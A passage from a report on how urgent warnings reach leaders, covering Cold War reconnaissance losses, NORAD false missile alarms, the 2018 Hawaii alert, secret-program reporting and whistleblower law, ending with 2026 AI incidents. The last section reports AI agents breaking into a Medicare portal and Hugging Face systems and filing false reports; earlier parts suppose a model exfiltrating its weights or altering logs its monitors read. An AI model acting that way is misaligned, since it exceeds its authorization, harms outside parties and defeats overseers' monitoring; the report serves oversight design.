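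The EC-121 inquiries led to more specific fixes. A naval board recommended fitting all reconnaissance aircraft with equipment that acknowledged warnings automatically. Because that would take time, the board also proposed letting the listening station broadcast directly to the plane through a patched connection, which would avoid decoding and re-encoding each warning on the way. The Joint Chiefs ordered this interim measure to begin on March 1, 1970, more than ten months after the shootdown. The Air Force set up offices in Japan and South Korea that combined intelligence with operational information and could send fighters to protect a plane.

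The Pike subcommittee wanted the Joint Chiefs to review the whole reconnaissance program and establish clear lines of command. It concluded from both North Korean cases that the system couldn't get timely and comprehensible information to decision-makers.

NSA's largest change came from a problem inside its own headquarters. On the night of the shootdown, Major General John Morrison, who ran its intelligence production, had to walk between several watch centers in a huge complex to collect the facts. He delayed one report so that separate groups of analysts could combine their findings, and it went out at 7:34 a.m., almost eight hours after the shootdown. Morrison pushed for a single operations center. Opposition within NSA and the lack of a suitable site slowed the plan, and the National Sigint Operations Center did not formally open until February 1973.

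Other changes removed people from danger without making warnings faster. The Navy restricted the EC-121 to safer areas and replaced it with a faster aircraft during the 1970s. The intelligence-ship program ended by late 1969, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

Gerhard and Millington report that in August 1967, two months after the attack on the *Liberty*, the House Appropriations Committee ordered its staff to study the military's worldwide communications. An Armed Services subcommittee reviewed them again after all three cases, and its report is dated May 10, 1971 (The Liberty Incident, *House Armed Services Committee Investigation (1971)*). That October, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard cited the *Pueblo*'s message problems when he discussed the need for better command and control. Commanders Digest (1974) reported that one order had reached all the major US commands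 in less than three minutes.

A single fast order, reported in a military publication, is weak evidence of lasting improvement. In the late 1970s, after more failures, the Pentagon invited outside academics to help fix its worldwide command and control system. According to Pearson's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (2000), the system was by then some 20 years old, and even some of its most enthusiastic supporters considered it less than effective.

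## Checking a warning in minutes: missile alerts and false alarms

The station that tracked the EC-121 spent almost an hour establishing the facts before it issued a CRITIC. US missile warning crews can't take that long. During the Cold War, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from the Soviet Union would have arrived in about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine off the coast could have arrived sooner. So the crews pass on an alarm first and check it while more senior people join the call. False alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to several investigations, whose records show how the checking worked and where it went wrong.

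### From the duty officers to the President

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee by two of its members, described the procedure for checking a warning. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and some minutes later radars detected the missile itself. NORAD's computers in Colorado analyzed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command center; and that center's backup in Maryland. The satellites and the coastal radars also sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four posts, so duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with the original data.

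When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | Duty officers at the four command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment conference | Also senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
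| Missile attack conference | Also the President and all other senior leaders | 0 |

The first level ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. Only about 3 percent of the possible threats went further. There were many alarms because some natural events resemble a missile launch in infrared, and a less sensitive satellite might have missed a real launch.

A conference on the evening of March 14, 1980, shows how quickly officials could check a missile warning. Soviet forces were firing missiles near the Kuril Islands for training, and one missile's possible impact points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) described these events to his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. At 9:32 the Pentagon convened a threat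 assessment conference, and the President's emergency command plane began to roll. Odom joined the call within a minute. The duty officers ended the conference five minutes after it began, because the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

Odom thought the officers might not have needed the conference but were prudent to call it. If the missile had been heading for Oregon, the White House would already have been listening. Starting the conference before the assessment was complete let two stages of the escalation overlap.

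### The 2011 instruction

The most detailed public source on more recent practice is SI 534-16, an instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) issued in 2011. Hayes (2026) examined a redacted copy in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* and cautioned that newer rules may have replaced it. Under the instruction, crews first distinguish an event from background noise such as auroras and solar glare, then determine whether its location and direction threaten US interests, and notify the command centers.

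For attacks on North America, STRATCOM relies on "dual phenomenology", which means detecting the missile with both infrared sensors and radar. Troops close to an enemy launch site don't have time for that, so their commanders have adopted what STRATCOM calls "assured" warning: they get the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. This is sensible if the usual response is to take shelter, since a soldier who does so needlessly loses only a few minutes.

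For these shorter-range missiles, the unit that detects a launch opens a voice conference, gives the number of launches and the country they came from, and polls the participants. If a participant doesn't answer, the unit says "Nothing Heard", moves on to the next, and normally tries the missing participant on another line. A central warning center then verifies the event and tells everybody which information it knows to be false. A unit that releases a false report must immediately send a cancellation and announce it by voice. STRATCOM takes over the assessment if the responsible command can't make one, whereas the Air Force's reporting rules don't provide for such a backup.

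Hayes criticizes STRATCOM for insisting so often that warnings be "unambiguous", since real information is usually degraded. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support this criticism, because in each case the duty officers had to decide between contradictory displays.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. A simulation used to test software had somehow entered the live warning system. The press blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

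*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the false alarm to the White House. Within 60 seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed signs that didn't fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a threat assessment conference concluded that the attack wasn't real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment, so the two times may refer to different events.

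Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the President's emergency command plane, without him aboard. Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces were alerted. Brown told President Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for them. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the underground launch centers for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's account. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had the official reports, but he also had an interest in reassuring the President.

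NORAD had seen the danger of testing on live computers and asked for a separate test system, but the request failed for lack of funds. It got one after the alarm, at a cost of $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later, a faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarms. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

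The timeline for June 3 combines Hart and Goldwater's report with Brown's memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 2:26 a.m.) | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles; its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
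| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already hit; the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of missiles. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so staff there couldn't see the false numbers NORAD was sending out. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data was wrong. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

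Still, the conference lasted 32 minutes, slightly longer than an ICBM's flight. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognized the error. They asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began during the search for the source of the bad data.

NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of June 6. A software change that should have caught the error didn't, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. GAO lists the incident as another threat assessment conference, but Brown mentions only a missile display conference, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm was contained at a lower level.

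The repairs were fairly simple. NORAD changed its line checks to ordinary test messages and installed a display of everything it sent to the other posts. It also set up an alarm to sound at NORAD if its system sent a message containing missile numbers. An AI project should likewise make sure its test messages can't turn into warnings if a few characters change.

A well-known story about one of these alarms appears in Robert Gates's memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. with a report of 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the President would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he waited for confirmation before calling Carter. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the President, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had seen no launches.

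The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 9, 1979, and Kimball dates them to June 3, 1980. PBS reports that the November alarm started shortly before 9 a.m., so June fits the hour of the calls much better. But Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at each step. But in 1985 testimony, GAO said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Both alarms came when nobody expected an attack, so they are weak evidence of how duty officers would behave if they did expect one.

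### Why a second sensor helps

Suppose a watch center gets one false alarm a month and one real event happens every ten years. Even if the sensor never misses a real event, the center receives 120 false alarms and one real one in ten years, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 121, or about 0.8 percent. An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 120 times but would miss the real event.

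Now add a second sensor that works in a different way. Assume that it detects 95 percent of real events and also responds, by coincidence, to 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms. If the second sensor agrees with the first, the odds that the event is real rise by a factor of 95:

(1 / 120) × (0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 0.79

Odds of 0.79 to 1 are a probability of 44 percent. The same result comes from counting the alarms expected in ten years.

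| What the officer knows | Real events | False alarms | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor only | 1 | 120 | 0.8% |
| Second sensor agrees | 0.95 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Second sensor is silent | 0.05 | 118.8 | 0.04% |
| Second sensor agrees, but a tenth of false alarms affect both | 0.95 | 13.1 | 7% |

A third independent sensor of the same quality would raise the chance of a real event from 44 percent to almost 99 percent. A sensor's silence is also informative, since it cuts that chance to about 1 in 2,400. The officers recognized the false alarms in 1979 and 1980 because other sensors were silent. They also had to know that those sensors were working, which is why Brown stressed this in his memorandum.

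The last row shows that agreement between two sensors is much weaker evidence if one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both. On November 9, three command posts saw an attack on their screens, but all three displays came from the same computers in Colorado, so they counted as one piece of evidence. On June 3, the errors were random and the screens disagreed, which helped expose the fault. It would have been harder to catch if the chip had sent every post the same plausible number.

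In an AI project, two monitoring programs that read the same log would have this problem. A record of outgoing traffic made by separate network equipment would be a better check on the engineer's log entry, especially if the model could alter the log.

### Acting before the check is finished

A 0.8 percent chance that an alarm is real may justify some responses but be far too low for others. The formula for deciding whether to send a warning also works here, with F now standing for the cost of responding to a false alarm. Assume again that a real event would cause a $1 billion loss and that the response would prevent it.

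- A $1 million precaution has the same 0.1 percent threshold as before, so the first alarm is enough.
- A response that would cost $100 million is worth it only above 9 percent. Agreement between two independent sensors justifies it at 44 percent, but agreement between the sensors with shared faults, at 7 percent, does not.

SAC followed roughly this logic. Starting the engines burned some fuel and interrupted some sleep, but crews could shut the engines down within minutes. A bomber still parked when a submarine missile arrived would have been lost. Hart and Goldwater considered the order prudent and pointed out that senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before bombers flew an attack mission. The same reasoning would favor first steps that an AI project can reverse.

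After June, SAC tightened its rule that the duty officer alert the bomber and tanker crews on any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first. The comparison took a little time, but on June 3 it would have shown that no sensor had detected the attack in NORAD's data.

Even a reversible step can have consequences that are hard to undo. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with their own alert. An unnamed defense official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

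Precautions can also continue after the reason for them has gone. On June 3, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its launch was a routine part of a threat assessment conference. It stayed in the air for several hours. Each automatic step therefore needs an automatic way to cancel it.

Hart and Goldwater also recommended that one command continue to decide whether the country was under attack while another managed the response. Everyone they asked agreed, but they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question. One argument for separation is that SAC's commander had a strong reason to protect the bombers early, and someone not responsible for them could judge the evidence more calmly.

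### Hawaii, January 2018

On January 13, 2018, a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile went out to phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii. The officer who sent it had to judge within minutes whether a message was real. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the initial findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigation.

The state's emergency management agency was running an unannounced drill at a shift change. The supervisor going off duty told the incoming one about it, but the incoming supervisor thought the drill was for the departing staff and wasn't there to oversee it. At 8:05 a.m. the departing supervisor called the watch center, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill."

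Three warning officers heard the recording over a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and of believing that the attack was real. That officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt, and the alert went out at 8:07. Investigators couldn't test this account because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. The other officers said they had known it was an exercise.

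STRATCOM's peacetime rule that an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report would not have prevented the false alert in Hawaii, because the officer there took two actions and meant both. Such a rule prevents accidental actions, whereas a second person might have caught the officer's mistaken belief. Hawaii now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. For an AI project, requiring a second person makes more sense before a disruptive response than before the engineer's first warning.

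The agency realized its mistake almost at once. Its director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, and at 8:10 told Pacific Command, which already knew there was no missile. But the correction didn't reach people's phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

- **8:07 to 8:27 (20 minutes).** Staff telephoned county agencies and broadcasters, while calls from the public jammed the agency's own lines. At 8:12 they canceled further transmission of the alert, but this neither recalled it from phones nor told anyone that it was false. They posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The governor passed it on at 8:24, having been unable to do so earlier because he didn't know his Twitter password.
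- **8:27 to 8:31 (4 minutes).** Staff discussed how to send a correction through the alert system. They called the Federal Emergency Management Agency, got through on the second attempt, and needed only 45 seconds to agree on the right type of message.
- **8:31 to 8:45 (14 minutes).** An official wrote the correction, and the agency sent it.

More than half of the delay passed before anyone met to discuss using the system that had sent the alert to send a correction. The agency had a ready-made message for a missile attack but none for a false alarm, because it had never planned for one. It has since written a false-alarm message. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the slow correction.

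### Do people stop listening?

Officials often say that false alarms make people ignore the next warning. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told a House subcommittee that the Hawaii alert had damaged the credibility of alerts in general. She headed the FCC bureau that investigated the alert and was well informed about it, but she gave no measurements of how people responded to later alerts. In 1980 Brown assured Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

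A State Department (1979) memorandum described nearly the opposite problem. Marshall Shulman, the department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" in handling them disturbed him. He worried that officials had become too comfortable with false alarms, which could make them slow to fix the causes and to respond.

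The missile warning crews, however, seem to have kept taking alarms seriously after repeated false ones. On June 6, 1980, SAC received almost the same false data as three days earlier and still sent its crews to start their engines. The duty officers also called more conferences about possible threats as the alarms continued, with 78 in all of 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. The increase may just reflect more Soviet launches, but it is not evidence that the officers had stopped checking.

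The June 6 alarm also ended in about half the time and stayed at a lower level. The officers may have learned to recognize a particular fault, or they may have begun to discount alarms of that kind. There was no real attack for them to miss, so the record can't show which explanation is right.

These crews also had less freedom to ignore an alarm than someone with a phone in Honolulu. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, regardless of what the officer thought of the previous alarm. Fatigue is more likely to affect decisions that the rules leave open, such as how quickly to look at an alarm or whether to wake a superior. A watch center can record how long its officers take to look at each alarm and to decide whether to wake a superior. If those times gradually increase, the center has reason to act before a real warning arrives.

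## Getting a warning out of a secret program

The missile warning crews of 1980 could telephone each other and describe what was on their screens, but staff in a special access program often can't. This is a US government program whose existence or details only a short list of cleared people may know, and a powerful AI project could well become one. If the engineer at 3 a.m. worked in such a program, the watch officer who answered the phone might not be on the list. The engineer would then break the secrecy rules by describing the danger, and the officer might not know whom to wake. Clearing every watch officer for every secret program would solve this, but it would add many people to lists that are meant to stay short.

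### CRESCENT EDGE

The Department of the Air Force has a procedure for this situation called CRESCENT EDGE, an OPREP-3 report that contains almost no information. Under the 2026 instruction, it works as follows:

1. The program manager decides that an event in the program needs attention at a higher level.
2. The caller opens a voice conference with the major command's center (or its Space Force equivalent) and the service watch cell, so both hear the report at once.
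3. The caller uses the flagword BEELINE or PINNACLE. Here it tells the centers which level of special access program management to contact.
4. The caller gives a name, a phone number and an office symbol, plus the program manager's contact details if the manager is someone else. The caller must not name the program or say what happened.
5. The watch cell notifies the department's special access program control office and the Space Force's integrated security division, whichever flagword the caller used.

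The instruction ends there. Presumably a cleared official then calls the number on a secure line and hears the actual warning.

The procedure saves time because nobody has to find a cleared watch officer, draft a text or decide how to classify it. The watch officer needs only a list of whom to call. But the escalation time continues after the call, because nobody with authority understands the danger yet. In an invented timeline, the engineer recognizes the danger at 3:35, when both the program manager and the senior official are at home without secure phones.

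| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Engineer phones the manager and says only "you need to come in" | 5 |
| Manager drives to the site | 30 |
| Manager reads the log and decides to report | 8 |
| CRESCENT EDGE call | 2 |
| Watch cell and control office reach a cleared official | 10 |
| Official drives to a secure phone | 40 |
| Engineer explains the danger | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** |

The official understands the warning at 5:15. The two drives take 70 of the 100 minutes, so secure phones in both homes would cut the total to 30. A faster CRESCENT EDGE call could save at most two minutes.

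The Department of the Air Force also lists no deadline for this report, although it does for NUCFLASH, PINNACLE and BEELINE reports. The caller knows from the voice conference that the two centers are listening, but not whether a cleared official will call back, and has no rule about when to try again if no call comes. A project that copied the procedure should set a time limit for the callback, like the five-minute limit for acknowledging a BEELINE.

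A watch officer who received two CRESCENT EDGE calls at once also could not tell which was more urgent. The project could fix this by adding a second code word and agreeing in advance that one means "call back today" and the other "call back now". Neither would reveal anything about the program.

### Secrecy rules for other urgent reports

Outside special access programs, the originator classifies each urgent report by its content and sends it on a network approved for that level. Reports may not go into the chat rooms or onto the usual reporting platform if they contain Restricted Data, which is mostly about the design of nuclear weapons, or Formerly Restricted Data, which is mostly about their military use. For these reports, the unit gives the first report by secure voice and sends the written one by classified email.

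An AI project at a nuclear weapons laboratory could therefore lose the use of chat if its warnings quoted the model's output, but they usually wouldn't need to. "The model is sending files to an outside machine" probably contains no weapons data, and the details can follow by a slower route. If the project writes a few such sentences in advance and has its security office approve them, the engineer won't have to judge at 3:35 a.m. what is safe to say.

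The same instruction lets military commanders, after carefully considering the risks, change how they transmit classified information when speed in combat outweighs secrecy. This exception would be of little use to the engineer, who isn't a commander and isn't in combat. Someone could argue that a foreign power's theft of a model is "combat-related", but that would be hard to settle in the middle of the night.

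An AI project could write its own exception, using the earlier formula to decide roughly when to allow it. Suppose the engineer could explain the danger immediately on an open line, with a 10 percent chance that a foreign intelligence service overhears something worth $50 million to the project. The average loss from using the open line is then $5 million, whether or not the danger is real. If the secure route would be too slow to prevent a $1 billion theft, the open line is the better choice whenever the chance of theft is above 0.5 percent. If a secure phone is five minutes away, using that is probably better.

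### The "urgent concern" process

US law has another route for classified warnings. An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government, and through that office to Congress. The process is slower than that name suggests. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, it goes to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

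These are upper limits, and an inspector general could act on the first day. But a complaint that took the full 21 days, about 3,000 times CRITIC's ten-minute target, would still be on time. Complaints also go to the wrong people for an emergency. Congress can investigate a project or cut off its money, but a committee can't stop a training run in the middle of the night.

Many AI projects would fall outside the process anyway. The statute, published on govinfo, names certain agencies whose staff can use it. Staff elsewhere qualify if the President has determined that their agency or unit mainly does foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work. Contractors to those agencies also qualify, so an NSA contractor could use the process, but an engineer on a Department of Energy science model probably couldn't. The complaint must concern a serious problem in an intelligence activity, a false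 statement to Congress, or retaliation for an earlier complaint. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count, and a manager might well describe a dispute over the safety of a training run as a policy difference.

The process is better suited to secret information than to urgent warnings. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, a summary of the statute, explains that people may give classified information to an inspector general, even if they lack clearance for it, as long as they follow the proper security rules. An engineer who came across a secret part of the project could therefore report it to an inspector general.

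A complaint filed in May 2025 shows where the process can get stuck. It came from someone in the intelligence community and was about the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. The Associated Press' *Attorney says Tulsi Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026) reported that, according to Gabbard's office, the inspector general's office found the complaint not credible. After such a finding, the law lets the complainant go directly to the committees, but only once the director has given instructions for doing so securely. The Debrief, a news site, noted that the law sets no deadline for those instructions, and that Gabbard reportedly didn't know until October that she had to give them.

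The complaint reached a small group of congressional leaders on February 2, 2026, more than eight months after it was filed. Three weeks later the complainant still had no instructions, according to a letter from two senior Democrats in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). Gabbard's office denied stalling. Security was a real difficulty. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", according to Mediaite's *Tulsi Gabbard Accused of Stonewalling Classified Whistleblower Complaint*, and even the complainant's lawyer wasn't allowed to read the complaint. Whatever caused the delay, the law had made the complainant depend on the person the complaint was about.

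A Senate bill would require inspectors general to give the security instructions instead, within seven days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May 2026. Seven days is still far too slow if a model is escaping, but the change would take that job away from an official with a personal interest in it.

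### Protection for AI whistleblowers

A CRESCENT EDGE call consists mostly of the caller's name, so the caller can't be anonymous. For slower disputes, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a surrogate represent the dissenter, who can then stay unnamed. In an emergency, the official needs to talk to the person who saw the log, so the law, rather than anonymity, has to protect that person.

Federal whistleblower protection depends largely on who employs the person giving the warning. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" but applies only to government employees. A separate law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, gives government contractors similar protection. Staff at private AI companies who aren't working on a government contract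 are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a dangerous model may not break any law.

Three federal proposals would fill some of the gaps:

- **The AI Whistleblower Protection Act.** Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers, and would cover threats to national security as well as to the public's health and safety. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced.
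- **An amendment to the annual defense bill.** Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed it in June 2026. It is nearly identical but also covers contractors, so it matters most for government projects.
- **The Great American AI Act.** This draft from two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, has its own whistleblower section. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

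None of the three appears to have become law by early October 2026. The defense bill has the best chance because Congress passes one every year, but it was still unfinished on October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both armed services committees.

California's SB 53 already protects safety disclosures, but only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of workers the law covers.

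Experts disagree about whether the "substantial and specific danger" standard suits AI. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that such a danger would be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts have never required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking, and that the bills require only a reasonable belief. That answers the worry about proof, but the standard might still exclude unlikely dangers. The engineer in the earlier example should send a warning at a 1 percent chance of theft, which a court might not call substantial. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal that would cover the engineer by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

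### When the project's leaders are the obstacle

The program manager decides whether to use CRESCENT EDGE, which is a more basic weakness than its missing deadline. A manager may have promised results by Friday, or may be responsible for the security lapse that let the model out. If the manager says no, the engineer has no other way under the instruction to start the report. The engineers at Morton Thiokol were in much the same position the night before the *Challenger* launch, even though no secrecy rule stopped them from calling someone else.

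Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a version of CRITIC that avoids this. Any government employee or contractor in the project could write a warning, and the NSA would deliver it to the President and the relevant teams in the project at the same time. Reports of dangerous capabilities would also go to the project's board, its internal auditors and a separate team that monitors risk. Project leaders could dispute a warning, but they couldn't keep it from the other recipients.

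To estimate how much the extra addressees help, suppose each one has a 20 percent chance of missing the warning or failing to act on it.

- With one addressee, the warning fails 20 percent of the time.
- With three who act independently, it fails 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).
- If all three have the same boss, who tells them to wait in one case out of ten, it fails about 11 percent of the time.

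Most of the benefit disappears in the last case, so at least one addressee should be outside the project's chain of command. One addressee also needs an explicit duty to respond, or each may assume that another is already responding. Sending the warning to everyone at once reveals the sender to any obstructive leader on the list, so an engineer who suspects the leaders of wrongdoing needs a list that leaves them out.

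Security is a good reason to keep the list of addressees short, since each of them could leak the secret, but it is not a good reason to limit the list to one person. The project can choose three or four people in advance and clear them for the program, so a warning never has to go to anyone new. A CRESCENT EDGE call reveals even less, although someone listening in would still learn which office had an emergency and when.

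A disloyal employee might also use safety warnings to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this seriously because the same plan would let any technical employee halt a training run. One alternative is to let staff only request a halt and require a compliance or risk team to review the request quickly. This works only if the review finishes before the harm occurs, so a 30-minute review would be too slow if the weights could be exfiltrated in 20 minutes.

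Hastings-Woodhouse responds to the fear of sabotage by proposing that anyone could order a short halt, but that extending it beyond an hour would require senior approval. A saboteur who forced a one-hour halt every week would take up 52 hours a year, or 0.6 percent of the project's running time, and would probably attract attention well before the year ended. Restarting a large training run can add to the lost time. A warning that stops nothing would disrupt the project even less, so the fear of sabotage is a much stronger reason to limit who can order a long halt than to limit who can send a warning.

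## How AI incidents reach governments in 2026

Military and intelligence channels aim to get a warning to top leaders in minutes, but when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) misbehaved in 2026, governments often heard about it weeks or months later. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in which agents they were training or testing had used outside computer systems in ways nobody had authorized. Although these were company projects rather than government ones, they show how long a developer can take to notice such an event and tell a government.

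| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | July | By July 23 | EU authorities, by September 18 | By July 23 |
| US visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | By October 9 |

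### 92 days to the Prime Minister's office

An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), acting prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics, not any individual's medical data. He objected much more strongly to the delay in reporting the breach.

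In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline that divides the delay into three parts.

| Period (Australian time) | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI had no record of the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
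| September 10 to about September 19 | 9 | The news traveled from the health agency to the Prime Minister's office |
| **Total** | **92** | |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It began the review because of the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the company's statement and Guardian reporting. Without the July incident, the initial 54-day delay might have been much longer.

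OpenAI then waited 29 days to notify the agencies because it wanted to finish investigating and give them a detailed account. The Air Force forbids its units to delay reports for this reason. The company later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A two-line message on August 12, with the details to follow, would have removed almost all of this delay and let the agency fix the flaw a month earlier, before anyone else found it.

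OpenAI finally emailed the message at 2:42 a.m. on September 10 to a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, missed the email on the first day, and saw it at 2:12 p.m. on September 11, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. The agency has a security operations center that works around the clock, but OpenAI had not written to it.

On Monday, three days after the discovery, the agency's security staff began checking whether the flaw was real, and their chief gave other technology executives a first warning. According to Bot Mutiny, the staff confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, September 15, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

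Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on September 22, 12 days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, so the details were available throughout those 12 days. A sender with a rule like the Air Force's five-minute limit on acknowledgments would have phoned long before then.

The escalation time depends on whose authority was needed. The agency's security chief had enough authority to have the portal repaired, and the warning reached that level in about 87 days. Getting OpenAI to stop a dangerous agent required someone who could put pressure on the company, and reaching such a person took closer to 92 days. The two figures are close because 83 days had passed before the email arrived, so even perfect handling in Canberra would have saved nine days at most.

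The agent had finished long before then, so the government had no running attack to stop, which may be why both OpenAI and the government worked at an ordinary pace. In its email, OpenAI described the breach as a security vulnerability and said it had found no sign of continuing access. An agency that received such an email about an attack in progress might have moved faster, but only after someone opened the email.

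### The Hugging Face break-in

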